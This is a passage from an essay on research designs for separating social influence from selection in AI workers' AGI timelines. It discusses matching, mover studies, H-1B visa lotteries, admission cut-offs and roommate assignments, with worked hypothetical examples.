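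They first estimated how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted the service. Then they matched users who had such friends with users who were about equally likely to have them but did not. In the first two-week comparison, people with at least one adopting friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as their matches. Methods that ignored homophily overestimated influence by 300–700%. Homophily explained just over half of the adoption among people with adopting friends. The remaining 49.8% was an upper limit on the share due to influence, because it could include the effects of homophily on traits missing from the data and of shared exposure to advertising.

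Adopting at about the same time was also weak evidence of influence. Friends were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates were random, but similarity explained much of this clustering. Two housemates who both shorten their timelines the week a model is released may likewise be similar people reacting to the same news. Aral and colleagues found that homophily was strongest among early adopters, so a study of the first believers in imminent AGI could overstate influence more than a study of recent converts.

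Matching can work well when the data are rich enough. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, tested it against an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some posts about links that friends had shared. Without adjustment, estimates from observational data overstated the effect of seeing such posts by 320%. Adjusting for demographic variables barely helped. Adjusting for a measure of closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias, which would leave an overestimate of roughly 29%. Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%.

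In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (2020), Easley, Patacchini and colleagues used machine learning to infer people's preferences from what they had adopted before. Matching on those preferences reduced the estimated role of peers significantly more than matching on earlier adoption or other observed characteristics did.

Few AI workers have a comparable record. Someone may have shared hundreds of links before a study begins, but she has probably changed her AGI timeline only a few times and may never have written it down. Public posts and entries on forecasting sites would help for the minority who have them. Age, degree and job title are easier to collect, but the Facebook result suggests that adjusting for them would remove little of the bias. Eckles and Bakshy also urge caution about rare or new behaviours, and quitting a job because AGI seems near is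 both rare and new.

### Modelling friendships and beliefs together

Matching is also less suitable when the belief itself brings people together. Aral and colleagues could reasonably assume that nobody made friends because of Yahoo! Go, but people do make friends because they both expect AGI soon. Researchers can allow for this with joint models, which use several rounds of surveys of the same network to estimate simultaneously how people's beliefs change in response to their friends and how people gain and drop friends in response to beliefs.

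If an engineer made three new friends with short timelines and then shortened her own, a joint model would attribute at least some of the change to influence. If she shortened hers before she met them, it would attribute the similarity to selection. Such a model would be clearly better than a single survey, and a large lab could collect the data by asking staff every few months about their forecasts and whom they talk to.

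But joint models don't remove latent homophily, the tendency to befriend people who share traits the data don't measure. Shalizi and Thomas note that the most successful joint models make strong assumptions about the mathematical form of both friendship formation and influence. They also assume that measured traits account for everything that links friendships and behaviour. An optimistic engineer might seek out other optimists in March, then shorten her timeline in June because of a new AI model. In the survey data, she would appear to have adopted her new friends' views. A joint model is therefore credible when friendships form around stated timelines, but not when they form around an unmeasured temperament.

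### Inferring the trait from the network

If similar people become friends, a researcher should be able to infer something about a person's hidden traits from her place in the network. The researcher could use the pattern of ties to sort people into communities, then compare people within the same community. Shalizi and McFowland (2016) prove in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* that this can work. Under their assumptions, a researcher with a large enough network can identify everyone's community almost perfectly, and the remaining bias in the estimate of influence shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

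The assumptions are demanding. The network must have formed exactly according to one of two standard models. In the first, people belong to separate communities, and in the second, they have positions in a continuous space and are more likely to befriend those nearby. The researcher must know which model is right and, if it is the first, how many communities there are. Any lasting trait that affects behaviour must either be fully reflected in a person's place in the network or be unrelated to that place. The effects on behaviour must also add up without interacting.

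Several of these conditions probably don't hold for San Francisco's AI workers. Their ties depend on employer, which is a category, and probably on optimism, which is a matter of degree. Shalizi and McFowland say there is no known way to fully recover a hidden trait that has both kinds of component and affects both ties and behaviour. Optimism might also shape an engineer's reaction to a new model but only slightly affect whom she has lunch with. Her place in the network would then tell us too little about her optimism.

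Later work suggests that results can depend heavily on the adjustment for latent homophily. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) analyses a network of 153 people, with age and church attendance among the measured traits. Estimates that ignored latent homophily gave the simplest and most consistent picture, but adjusting for it changed that picture. Two methods that should agree in large networks also disagreed somewhat, possibly because the network was too small, the records of ties contained errors or the network model was wrong. A study of one AI lab's research staff could face all three problems.

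### Putting limits on influence

Researchers may be able to show that influence exists even if they can't determine its exact strength. *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2012) derives tests that allow for any number of hidden traits. The tests use yes-or-no data on pairs of people over several periods, such as whether each person expects AGI within ten years. One test uses four periods and a statistic that must average zero if neither person influences the other. In a simple model in which one person copies the other's previous answer with probability *δ* and otherwise answers at random, the average is −3*δ*/16, so enough data would reveal even slight copying.

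These tests assume that a person with given traits and a given current answer is equally likely to change that answer in every period, unless a friend influences them. That is hard to believe about AGI timelines. An engineer with a long timeline was probably more likely to shorten it in November 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, than in a month without major news.

Clark's method needs only two rounds of data and asks how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain the result. It begins with a ratio, which is 29% divided by 20%, or about 1.46, for the invented engineers. It then divides this by a factor that represents the largest distortion the trait could cause. The factor is the product of two terms, one for engineers whose friends had short timelines and one for those whose friends had long ones. Each term has the form

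*B* = *rs*/(*r* + *s* − 1)

where *r* is how many times as likely the most susceptible type is to switch as the least susceptible, and *s* measures how unevenly the types are distributed. Optimists were five times as likely to switch as sceptics, so *r* is 5. They made up 48% of the engineers whose friends had short timelines, 33% of all 600 and 25% of those whose friends had long ones. The values of *s* are therefore about 1.44 and 1.33, and the combined factor is about 1.66. Dividing 1.46 by 1.66 gives 0.88. Since this is below 1, the analyst could not claim to have found influence, which is correct.

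A real analyst wouldn't know these values. An analyst who assumed that optimists were only twice as likely to switch would calculate a factor of 1.35 and a lower limit of 1.08, and wrongly conclude that friends had influenced one another.

Clark applied the method to the US House of Representatives, which rejected a bank bailout on September 29, 2008, and passed a revised version four days later after 58 members switched from no to yes. Among members who first voted no, the chance of a later yes, adjusted for party, was 27.3% when a colleague they worked with had first voted yes and 23.7% when that colleague had first voted no. The ratio of these figures, 1.15, remained statistically distinguishable from 1 if the hidden trait was a quarter as strong as party, but not if it was half as strong.

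A study of AI workers could use a measured trait such as employer as a similar benchmark. It would also have to assume that hidden optimism stayed fixed between the two surveys and that the friendships formed before the first survey. Those assumptions are plausible over a few months, and the method lets critics who still disagree state how strong they think the hidden trait is. But it may rarely detect influence where selection is also strong. In Clark's simulations, the main test detected real influence 68% of the time when the hidden trait had no effect on the outcome, 29% when the effect was moderate and 2% when it was strong.

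## Following people before and after they move

A mover design surveys people before they join San Francisco's AI scene, so researchers don't have to guess what they believed when they arrived. It requires repeated forecasts from people who move and, over the same period, from people who don't move, but no record of who talks to whom.

### Running the study

Recruitment has to begin before people decide to move. A study might sign up machine-learning students, engineers and fellowship applicants in Toronto, London and Bangalore, most of whom will stay where they are. In the first survey, participants name the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely, estimate the probability that it will arrive by each of a few fixed years, and explain their answers in a paragraph. They also say where they get their ideas about AI, how many people they know in the Bay Area, and whether they hope to move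 there. The reasons they write down then are more reliable than those they would reconstruct in 2029, when they may have forgotten what they used to expect.

The researcher then repeats the same survey about every three months, wherever people go and whether or not they still work in AI. Anyone who takes a job in San Francisco counts as a mover. The researcher compares each mover with stayers who do similar work and began with similar forecasts, because someone who expects AGI in 2040 may react to the next model differently from someone who expects it in 2070.

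Finding such stayers is hard because people's answers vary from one survey to the next. Suppose the stayers in Toronto say 2046 on average, and a researcher picks those who said 2040 in March. Some of them consistently expect AGI in 2040, but others usually say 2045 and had just seen an impressive demonstration. By June the group's average might shift back to 2042 even if no one had learned anything new. Compared with this group, moving would seem to have made movers who still said 2040 two years more optimistic. Matching people on their average answer over several surveys would remove much of this error.

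### An example with dates

In a hypothetical study, a group of engineers move from Toronto to San Francisco in 2027. In 2026 and 2028, the researcher surveys them, the engineers who stay in Toronto, and the established residents of San Francisco.

| Group | Average AGI date in 2026 | Average AGI date in 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers in Toronto | 2046 | 2044 | 2 years earlier |
| Movers | 2040 | 2035 | 5 years earlier |
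| Residents of San Francisco | 2034 | 2032 | 2 years earlier |

In both surveys, stayers expect AGI 12 years later than residents do. In 2026 the future movers already expect it 6 years sooner than the stayers do, so half of the gap existed before the move. By 2028 the movers' expected date is 5 years earlier than it was in 2026. The stayers' expected date is also 2 years earlier, presumably because of news that reached both cities, so the other 3 years of the movers' change are the estimated effect of moving. The movers still expect AGI 3 years later than the residents do, and the study does not explain this remaining difference.

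Influence might take longer than a year. The residents may also have come at a time when only the most convinced engineers moved, or the doubters who came with them may have left. If a third survey in 2030 showed that the movers' date had kept getting closer to the residents' date, slow influence would become a more likely explanation for the last 3 years.

### The regression

A study with many cities and dates needs a regression in place of subtraction by hand. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, used one to find out why Americans in some regions receive much more medical care than those in others. Applied to AGI forecasts, and leaving out their controls for age, it is

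*y*ᵢⱼₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ + *τ*ₜ + *ρ*ᵣ + *ε*ᵢⱼₜ

- *y*ᵢⱼₜ is the AGI date that person *i* gives at time *t*, when she lives in city *j*.
- *α*ᵢ is whatever makes her dates consistently early or late wherever she lives.
- *γ*ⱼ is the effect of living in city *j*.
- *τ*ₜ is the effect of news that reaches everyone by time *t*.
- *ρ*ᵣ is the effect of being *r* months before or after a move to any city, and is zero for stayers.
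- *ε*ᵢⱼₜ is everything else.

The researcher can separate a city's effect from the outlook of its residents only if some people move, because a person's *α*ᵢ stays the same when they change cities. The hidden optimism that confounds network studies does not bias this estimate, provided that it shifts a person's predicted date by the same amount in every survey.

Starting a new job in a new city may change people's forecasts wherever they go, and the time-since-move term allows for this. But if every mover in the data goes from Toronto to San Francisco, the researcher can't separate the effect of San Francisco from the effect of moving. Finkelstein and colleagues point out that moves in the opposite direction solve this problem. Suppose that, after subtracting the stayers' change, people who move to San Francisco bring their expected AGI date forward by 3 years, and people who move from there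 to Toronto push theirs back by 1. San Francisco's effect is half the difference between the two changes, (−3 − 1)/2 = −2 years. The remaining −1 year is the effect of moving.

An event study is a version of the regression that estimates the change separately for each period before and after the move, so it shows how quickly people adjust. It measures movers' changes as a share of the gap between the two cities. On a scale where 0 is the Toronto average and 1 is the San Francisco average, the movers in the invented example were at 0.5 before they left and 0.75 afterwards, so the move accounts for a quarter of the gap. The standard calculation would attribute the other three quarters to differences between people, including the 3 years that the example left unexplained. If influence takes several years, an analyst who stopped following the movers in 2028 would count some of it as selection.

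### What can go wrong

Some people change their AGI forecasts before they move. An engineer in Toronto might read about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, change her AGI date from 2045 to 2032, and take a job in San Francisco in January for that reason. If she was last surveyed in September, the whole 13-year change will look like an effect of living in San Francisco. Frequent surveys can reveal changes that happen before a move, including gradual ones. *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?* (Cantoni and Pons, 2022) tracked Americans who changed states and found that their likelihood of being registered as Republicans began to shift slightly towards their destination's average before they left.

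If someone suddenly changes their mind about AGI and moves because of it, their views may show no trend beforehand. Finkelstein and colleagues could partly check for this kind of problem in their study of medical care. If medical emergencies had prompted people to move, treatment should have risen sharply and then faded, and they saw no such pattern. The check would be less useful here because a new AGI timeline may not fade. It would help to ask movers when they decided to move, and to count the move from that month rather than from the month they arrived.

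Movers may also react more strongly than stayers to the same news. The regression removes constant differences between people but not differences in how they respond to a new model. In the example, the stayers as a whole brought their date forward by 2 years. If the stayers who began near 2040 brought theirs forward by 3, they would be a better guide to how the movers' dates would have changed in Toronto, and the estimated effect of moving would fall from 3 years to 2. Even these stayers may react less strongly to news than the movers. People who still live in Toronto in 2028 but plan to move in 2029, or who turned down a Bay Area job for family reasons, may be more similar to the movers. Visa lotteries could offer a still better comparison, because chance decides who can go.

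Some of the future movers' 6-year head start could come from Bay Area podcasts and forums they followed before moving. Stayers may follow the same forums, so part of their 2-year change, which the study subtracts, could also be Bay Area influence. A mover design measures the effect of living in San Francisco, which could be much smaller than the effect of the community based there. The first survey's questions about sources and contacts would at least show whether people with stronger ties to the Bay Area already expected AGI sooner.

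Dropout can make the effect look too large. Suppose 100 movers are sent a survey in 2028. On average, 80 of them expect AGI in 2033 and the other 20 expect it in 2043, so the overall average is 2035. If those 20 have lost interest in AGI and ignore the survey, the movers' average seems to have shifted from 2040 to 2033, and the estimated effect of the move rises from 3 years to 5. Comparing each remaining mover with her own earlier answers does not help if the 80 and the 20 both started with an average of 2040. The researcher should try hard to get one last answer from people who stop responding, even if it is only a year sent by text.

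Asking how many years away AGI is can also make people's forecasts appear to change when they haven't. Someone who always expects AGI in 2040 will say 14 years in 2026 and 12 in 2028. Subtracting the stayers' change from the movers' removes the problem if the analyst works in plain years, since everyone's answer shrinks by 2, but not if she uses logarithms, which measure proportional change. A stayer who always expects AGI in 2046 goes from 20 years to 18, a fall of 10%, while a mover who always expects it in 2040 goes from 14 to 12, a fall of 14%. The mover seems to have shortened her timeline by more, though neither has changed her mind. It is safer to ask for a calendar year, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for one question in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and to count every answer from the same starting date.

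### Patients and voters who moved

Finkelstein and colleagues studied patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. After adjustment for age, sex and race, Medicare spent $14,423 on the average patient in Miami in 2010 and $7,819 in Minneapolis. Spending might be higher in Miami because patients there are sicker or want more treatment, or because doctors there order more of it. The researchers followed 2.5 million patients between 1998 and 2008, about half a million of whom moved once between hospital regions. In the year of a move, a patient's use of care shifted about halfway from the old region's average to the new region's, and it then stayed nearly flat for up to nine years. Finkelstein and colleagues concluded that patients accounted for 47% of the gap between high-use and low-use regions and places for the other 53%.

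Cantoni and Pons used the same method on records of 14.3 million Americans who moved between states once from 2008 to 2018. Place accounted for 37% of the gap in turnout between high- and low-turnout states. Movers' turnout changed by the first election after the move, and the change did not grow later. They take this as a sign that voting rules and close contests affect turnout more than peers do. Party affiliation changed more gradually, especially among people who moved between states with the same primary election rules, which they interpret as evidence that peers influence partisanship more than turnout.

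| Outcome | Share of the gap due to place | When movers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of health care | 53% | At once, then almost flat |
| Voting | 37% | By the first election, with no later increase |
| Affiliation with either major party | 44% | Mostly by the first election |
| Affiliation with the Democratic Party | 29% | Mostly by the first election |
| Affiliation with the Republican Party | 22% | Partly by the first election, then further |

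These are analogies, and none of the percentages is an estimate for AGI timelines. Even within health care, the share due to patients ranged from 9% for diagnostic tests to 71% for emergency room visits. The results do show that people can keep much of their old behaviour when they move and still change substantially. Anyone arguing that San Francisco's short timelines come entirely from selection or entirely from influence would need evidence that AI workers differ from these patients and voters.

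AI workers probably differ from patients in why they move. Many engineers move to San Francisco because of what they believe about AI, but few people move to a city because of how its doctors practise. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a separate survey of older Americans in which the most common reason for moving was to be near or with children (31%), and only 13% moved because of health problems or services. Before moving, patients who went to a high-use region used only slightly more care than their neighbours, by about a tenth of the difference between the regions. Changes of mind that cause a move are therefore a much greater threat to a study of AI workers than to a study of patients.

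The share due to people also includes more than selection. In the health study, it covers everything patients take with them when they move, even habits they may have learned in the place they left. An engineer who grew up in Palo Alto and expects AGI soon would add to this share in San Francisco, although she didn't choose the city for its beliefs and may have absorbed them as a teenager in Palo Alto.

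The shares also depend on how an analyst defines them. Finkelstein and colleagues calculated that making patients alike everywhere would remove 56% of the variation between regions, while making places alike would remove 72%. These add up to more than 100% because patients who want more care tend to live where doctors provide more. If convinced engineers also tend to go where influence is strongest, selection and place could each account for most of the variation in timelines when measured this way.

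Local customs can also affect the measurements. Doctors in some regions diagnose more readily, and Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that such differences account for about half of the regional variation in recorded health. Engineers in San Francisco might likewise learn to give earlier dates for AGI without changing what they believe. A mover study would then show a real effect of place, but only on their answers.

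Cantoni and Pons had a similar difficulty, because voters can change their registration to suit local rules without changing their politics. When they tried to isolate partisanship, they could only narrow place's share of the gap to 24–60% for Democrats and 15–68% for Republicans. The ranges were this wide even with data on millions of movers, so a larger sample of engineers will not make up for an ambiguous question about AGI.

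Political beliefs may be a closer analogy than medical care. In *Places and preferences*, Gallego, Buscha and colleagues (2016) tracked the left–right position and party identification of thousands of people in England over 18 years, before and after they moved between areas with different politics. They found both selection into areas and assimilation to the majority view, but these effects depended on the type of area people moved to. A newcomer to a Berkeley group house and one who commutes from a suburb to a chip company may likewise have very different experiences, so an average for the whole Bay Area could hide a strong effect on a few people.

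### Records that already exist

A new panel would take years to produce results, but some existing records could provide weaker evidence sooner. The simplest source is people who have answered the same survey more than once, as some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists have. Asking them where they lived each time they answered would show whether any had moved to the Bay Area, though very few may have.

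AI Impacts anonymises the responses it publishes from its survey of AI researchers, so outsiders cannot link them to later jobs. If the survey team can still identify people who answered more than once, it could ask their permission to link their answers to their later jobs. It would also have to compare answers to the same form of the question, because asking for a year and asking for a probability can produce very different timelines.

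The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, invites the public to make predictions each year. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the 2025 participants gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Anyone who takes part in more than one year leaves a series of dated forecasts. But people who already expect such AI by 2030 can't shorten their timelines by many years after they move, so the survey is a poor place to look for that change. Every question is also optional, and those who skip the one about human-level AI may differ from those who answer it.

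Public forecasting sites have one advantage, which is that they can keep the same question open for years and record the date of each prediction. But many users are pseudonymous, and a forecast last updated in 2024 may no longer match what the user believes. Cantoni and Pons describe a similar problem with voters whose politics shift before they move but who change their registration only afterwards. When they looked separately at voters who had updated their registration shortly before moving, they found similar results. A researcher could likewise include only forecasters who revised their AGI date in the three months before they moved to San Francisco.

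Researchers could cover more people by combining old posts with job histories. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of around 2031 at the time of one tweet. A researcher could collect many such dates and use public CVs to find out where each person was living at the time. She should record the year each person gave, not just whether they expected human-level AI by 2030. Otherwise, if Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2030, he would look like a convert to short timelines, even though 2031 is already a short timeline.

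People tend to post about their timelines just after changing them, and a new job at an AI lab may give them a reason to post more often or to stop. Their posts would therefore be better evidence of how some people's views changed than of the average change. The posts could still show how many of these people had adopted a short timeline before they moved.

The regression requires moves both into and out of the Bay Area. It also assumes that leaving reverses the effect of arriving, as Finkelstein and colleagues found for moves between high-use and low-use regions. That may not be true for beliefs, because an engineer who has seen what an unreleased model can do will still remember it after she returns to Toronto. If, compared with stayers, newcomers to San Francisco expect AGI 3 years sooner than before and people who leave don't change their forecasts, the estimated effect of San Francisco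 is (−3 − 0)/2 = −1.5 years. The other 1.5 years are treated as an effect of moving to any city. Researchers should therefore report arrivals and departures separately before combining them.

### How many people it would take

As in the earlier selection example, it makes sense to analyse the logarithm of each person's timeline, here counted in years from a fixed starting date. A difference of 0.2 in these logs corresponds to a timeline about 18% shorter, such as 16.4 years instead of 20. With the same standard deviation of 0.8, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference:

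*n* ≈ 16 × (0.8/0.2)² = 256

With the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the study would need about 256 movers and 256 comparable stayers to answer the final survey. If 30% drop out, it would have to start with about 366 in each group.

Surveying the same people repeatedly can reduce the sample size needed. If their earlier and later log forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the change is only about 0.51, and roughly 100 people per group would be enough. With a correlation of 0.5, analysing changes would not reduce the sample size at all. Nobody can be sure of the correlation in advance, particularly in a year when AI news leads many people to revise their forecasts.

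To end up with 256 movers, the researcher also has to recruit a much larger group, because she starts before she knows who will move. If one in twenty moves to the Bay Area during the study, she needs about 5,100 people at the start, or about 7,300 if 30% drop out. She could recruit far fewer by starting with people who already have a Bay Area job offer, but many of them would have revised their timelines before the first survey. As a compromise, she could recruit applicants to fellowships and labs, who are fairly likely to move but don't yet know whether they will get in.

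The calculation treats movers' forecasts as independent, but social influence may lead movers who join the same team to adopt the same forecast. If they work in teams of ten and the correlation between teammates' forecasts is 0.1, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many movers, or about 486. Recruiting people who will join many different employers would keep that number down.

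## Using lotteries, admission cut-offs and assigned peers

Unlike a mover design, a fair lottery can rule out the possibility that people changed their minds about AGI first and moved because of it. Suppose 1,000 engineers want to work in San Francisco, 400 of them are optimists about technology, and a computer picks 500 winners at random. About 200 optimists will win and about 200 will lose, because their optimism can't affect the draw. Traits that nobody has measured, and anything the engineers read the week before, will also be split about evenly between winners and losers. If, a year later, the winners expect AGI sooner than the losers do, by more than luck would explain, something that followed from winning must have caused the difference.

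The draw holds selection constant because everyone in it has already chosen to go. To measure selection, the researcher could survey the entrants before the draw and compare them with similar engineers who never applied.

### The H-1B visa lottery

The US government runs the largest lottery of this kind, for H-1B visas, which let American employers temporarily hire foreigners for jobs that require a specialised degree. Each year 65,000 visas are available, plus 20,000 for people with a US master's degree or higher. In March, employers register the people they want to hire. If there are too many, the government holds a draw, and the winners can start work in October.

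Until recently, everyone with the same qualifications had roughly the same chance of selection in the H-1B lottery. That changed in February 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) took effect. The government sorts wages for each occupation and area into four levels. A person offered a wage at the top level now gets four entries in the draw, and people at the lower levels get three, two or one. Before the first weighted draw, the department projected a 15% chance of selection at the lowest level and 61% at the highest, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Registrations fell by 38.5% to 211,600 (SHRM, *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H1B Visa Cap*), so the actual chances were probably higher.

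Weighting a lottery by wage level brings back the confounding that a lottery is supposed to remove. For example, 1,000 entrants at the lowest wage level might expect AGI in 16 years on average, and 1,000 at the highest might expect it in 10. If the first group had a 15% chance of winning and the second had 61%, winners would expect AGI in 11.2 years on average and losers in 14.1. Winning would seem to have shortened timelines by almost three years, even though nobody had moved yet.

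To correct for this, the researcher should compare winners only with losers at the same wage level, who had the same number of entries. People with US advanced degrees should also be analyzed separately, since those who miss out in the main draw get a second chance at the extra 20,000 places. Adjusting for salary alone would not be enough, because the wage levels also depend on occupation and location. The Economic Innovation Group's *DHS Should Revise Proposed H-1B Weighted Lottery to Prioritize Top Talent* found that 20% of successful applicants at the lowest level in fiscal year 2024 earned more than the bottom tenth of winners at the highest level.

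Employers can also try to improve a candidate's odds by reclassifying the job at a higher wage level. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *How Strategic Reclassification Can Undercut the New H-1B Lottery Design* (2026) estimates that if employers do this, people originally at the lowest level would make up 21% of those selected instead of 13%. A lab might do this for the engineers it most wants, who may also be the most convinced that AGI is near. The comparison between lottery winners and losers would still be valid if the researcher used the wage level on the registration form, because the draw comes afterwards.

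### A disputed fee

President Trump further complicated matters in September 2025 by introducing a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers hired from abroad. The fee did not apply to people already in the United States who were changing from another visa, so employers had a strong reason to prefer foreign graduates of American universities (Adams and Reese, *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*, 2026). Of those selected in the 2026 draw, 71.5% had US advanced degrees, up from 57% the year before, though weighting may have contributed to the rise.

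The fee's future is unclear. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026 (NPR, *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100K fee on new H-1B visas*, 2026), and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump still extended the fee in September for another year, to September 21, 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security has proposed a separate charge of $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limits, including those for people already in the country (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026).

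A fee changes who enters the lottery, though the draw is no less random. If few employers register people from abroad, most entrants will already live in the United States, and some will have spent years in the Bay Area. For them, the lottery decides who can stay. Someone who loses and returns to Bangalore after three years in Berkeley keeps her memories and friendships from there. The study should therefore report results separately for people who registered from abroad.

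The fee can also bias a study. Employers pay it when they file a petition, which they do only after a candidate has won the lottery, so a company might pay for the winners it values most and drop the rest. A study that counted only the winners who got visas would then reintroduce selection. It should compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, whether or not the winners got visas.

### From winning a visa to living in the Bay Area

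Not all winners will end up in the Bay Area, and some losers will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of winners and 20% of losers live there a year later. The winners' average log forecast is 0.10 lower, which makes their typical timeline about 10% shorter. Since winning raised the share living in the Bay Area by only half, the estimated effect of living there is

0.10 / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20

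or a timeline about 18% shorter.

This estimate applies only to the half of the entrants whose residence the lottery decided. If winning never stops anyone from living in the Bay Area, another 20% would have lived there even if they had lost, and 30% would have lived elsewhere even if they had won. The lottery can't be used to estimate how living in the Bay Area affects either group.

Statisticians call the draw an instrumental variable, something that changes people's exposure to a cause and affects the outcome only through that exposure. The second condition is doubtful here. A winner might join an AI lab's office in Seattle, use its unreleased models and come to expect AGI sooner without ever living in San Francisco. A loser might become disillusioned with the whole industry. If disappointment accounted for 0.02 of the 0.10 difference, the effect of living in the Bay Area would be 0.08/0.50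 = 0.16, which makes the expected time to AGI about 15% shorter.

Even if the condition holds, the 18% reflects everything that comes with living in the Bay Area. The winner gets new colleagues, but she probably also gets a different employer, a higher salary, shares in an AI company and access to models that outsiders can't use. Any of these could make her expect AGI sooner. The lottery can show that moving changed her forecast, but not which part of the move was responsible.

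### Who enters, and who can get in another way

If the hypothetical engineer from Toronto is Canadian, she may qualify for a TN visa, which has no lottery. Adams and Reese also suggest the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability and the L-1 for employees who transfer within a company. Universities and nonprofit research organisations can hire H-1B workers outside the annual limits, so someone who isn't selected in the lottery for a lab job might still join a research nonprofit in Berkeley. The AI researchers with the strongest records have the most alternatives, so a lottery study would reveal least about them.

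Because the labs pay highly, many of their engineers probably qualify for the top wage level, where most entrants may win the lottery. That would leave few losing entrants to compare with the winners.

By the rule of thumb from the mover design, detecting a difference of 0.10 at a standard deviation of 0.8 takes 16 × (0.8/0.10)² = 1,024 people in each group, or 2,048 altogether. If 61% of entrants win, the total rises slightly, to about 2,160. At the lowest wage level, where the projected chance of winning was 15%, it would be about 3,950. If 1% of the 211,600 registrations in 2026 were for AI workers with Bay Area job offers, there would be only about 2,100 such people, and nearly all of them would have to answer. Surveying entrants before the draw as well as after it would allow changes in their forecasts to be analysed, which would reduce the requirement to about 410 per group if the two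 forecasts have a correlation of 0.8.

The next draw is in March 2027, so researchers who wanted forecasts from before the draw would have to recruit participants through employers and immigration lawyers that winter. The government doesn't give researchers a list of losers. Losers also have little reason to keep answering questions about an industry they failed to join, and if the sceptics among them drop out first, the study will understate the effect.

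A researcher could contact people who entered the H-1B lottery in 2024 or 2025, before weighting began, and ask when they now expect AGI. She wouldn't need to know their original forecasts, because chance made the winners and losers alike at the start. Earlier draws are less suitable because several employers could register the same person, improving that person's odds. In the draw for fiscal year 2024, held in 2023, 408,891 of the 758,994 eligible registrations were for people who had more than one, according to WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*. From the next draw onwards, each person counted once.

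People who lost in 2024 could enter again in 2025, and some will have won. The researcher should still classify them by their first draw. Moving them to the winners' group would add people who were persistent enough to re-enter, and persistent people may be more likely to believe that AGI is near.

### Just above and just below the line

Bay Area fellowships such as MATS reject many more people than they accept. Their strongest and weakest applicants differ in many ways, but the last person admitted may be almost identical to the first person rejected. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below the admission cut-off.

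Suppose a programme scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone who scores at least 80. A researcher later asks all the applicants when they expect AGI and plots their answers against their scores. If the expected time to AGI falls gradually as scores rise but drops suddenly at 80, the sudden drop is the estimated effect of admission.

Widening the band of scores around the admission cut-off brings in more people but makes the comparison less fair, because selection then accounts for more of the difference between the two groups. Suppose each extra point is associated with a log forecast 0.02 lower, and admission itself lowers it by 0.20. If a researcher averages everyone within 10 points of the cut-off on each side, the two groups' scores will differ by about 10 points, which adds another 0.20 to the gap. She would report an effect of about 0.40, twice the real one. Fitting a separate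 trend on each side removes this error if the trends have the right shape.

MATS matches fellows with mentors, so an applicant's chances depend partly on which mentors she applied to and how many places they had. There may therefore be dozens of cut-offs rather than one, and a researcher would need each mentor's ranking from before any offers went out. Selectors can also move applicants they favour above a cut-off. If they favour applicants who talk urgently about AI risk, people just above the cut-off will already expect AGI sooner than people just below it. An unusual cluster of scores exactly at the cut-off would be a warning sign, as would a sharp difference between the forecasts that applicants just above and just below it gave when they applied.

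The greatest obstacle is sample size. If each round had 40 applicants close enough to the cut-off on each side, the study would take seven rounds to reach 256 per side. If half of the rejected applicants found another way to the Bay Area, the difference between the two groups would shrink by half. The study would then need 1,024 applicants per side, or 26 rounds, and AI would have changed greatly by the time it finished. Several fellowships could pool their applicants, but they differ in length, subject and how much their fellows mix with the local AI community.

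A programme could provide better evidence by drawing lots among its borderline applicants. It might admit the best 100 outright and fill the last 20 places at random from the next 60. If its selectors can't tell those 60 apart, this would barely lower the quality of its intake. Each round would supply only 20 winners and 40 losers, but researchers could compare them without assuming how AGI expectations vary with application scores.

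### Berkeley or London

Admission changes a person's work and prospects as well as her location. A programme with two sites, such as Anthropic's fellowship, can keep more of these the same. It could take the fellows who were willing and legally able to work in either Berkeley or London and randomly assign each to one of the cities. Both groups would have passed the same selection and could have the same employer, pay and access to models, so the lottery would determine only their city and whatever came with it.

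If most mentors are in Berkeley, the fellows there will get more of their time, so a difference in timelines between the Berkeley and London fellows might reflect better supervision rather than socialising. London also has AI labs and safety organisations, so the study would compare Berkeley with another place where people are already enthusiastic about AI. A small difference would not show that social influence is weak, since both groups might have shortened their timelines by similar amounts.

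Four months may also be too short. The researcher should keep surveying both groups after the fellowship ends and classify them by their original fellowship city, even if London fellows later move to San Francisco.

### Roommates

Universities often assign first-year roommates with little regard to their opinions, which makes roommates good subjects for studying influence. Strother, Piston and colleagues (2021) used such assignments in *College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology*. They found that students' political views moved closer to their roommates' over time and that the effect was strongest among conservatives, but found little evidence that students as a whole became more liberal.

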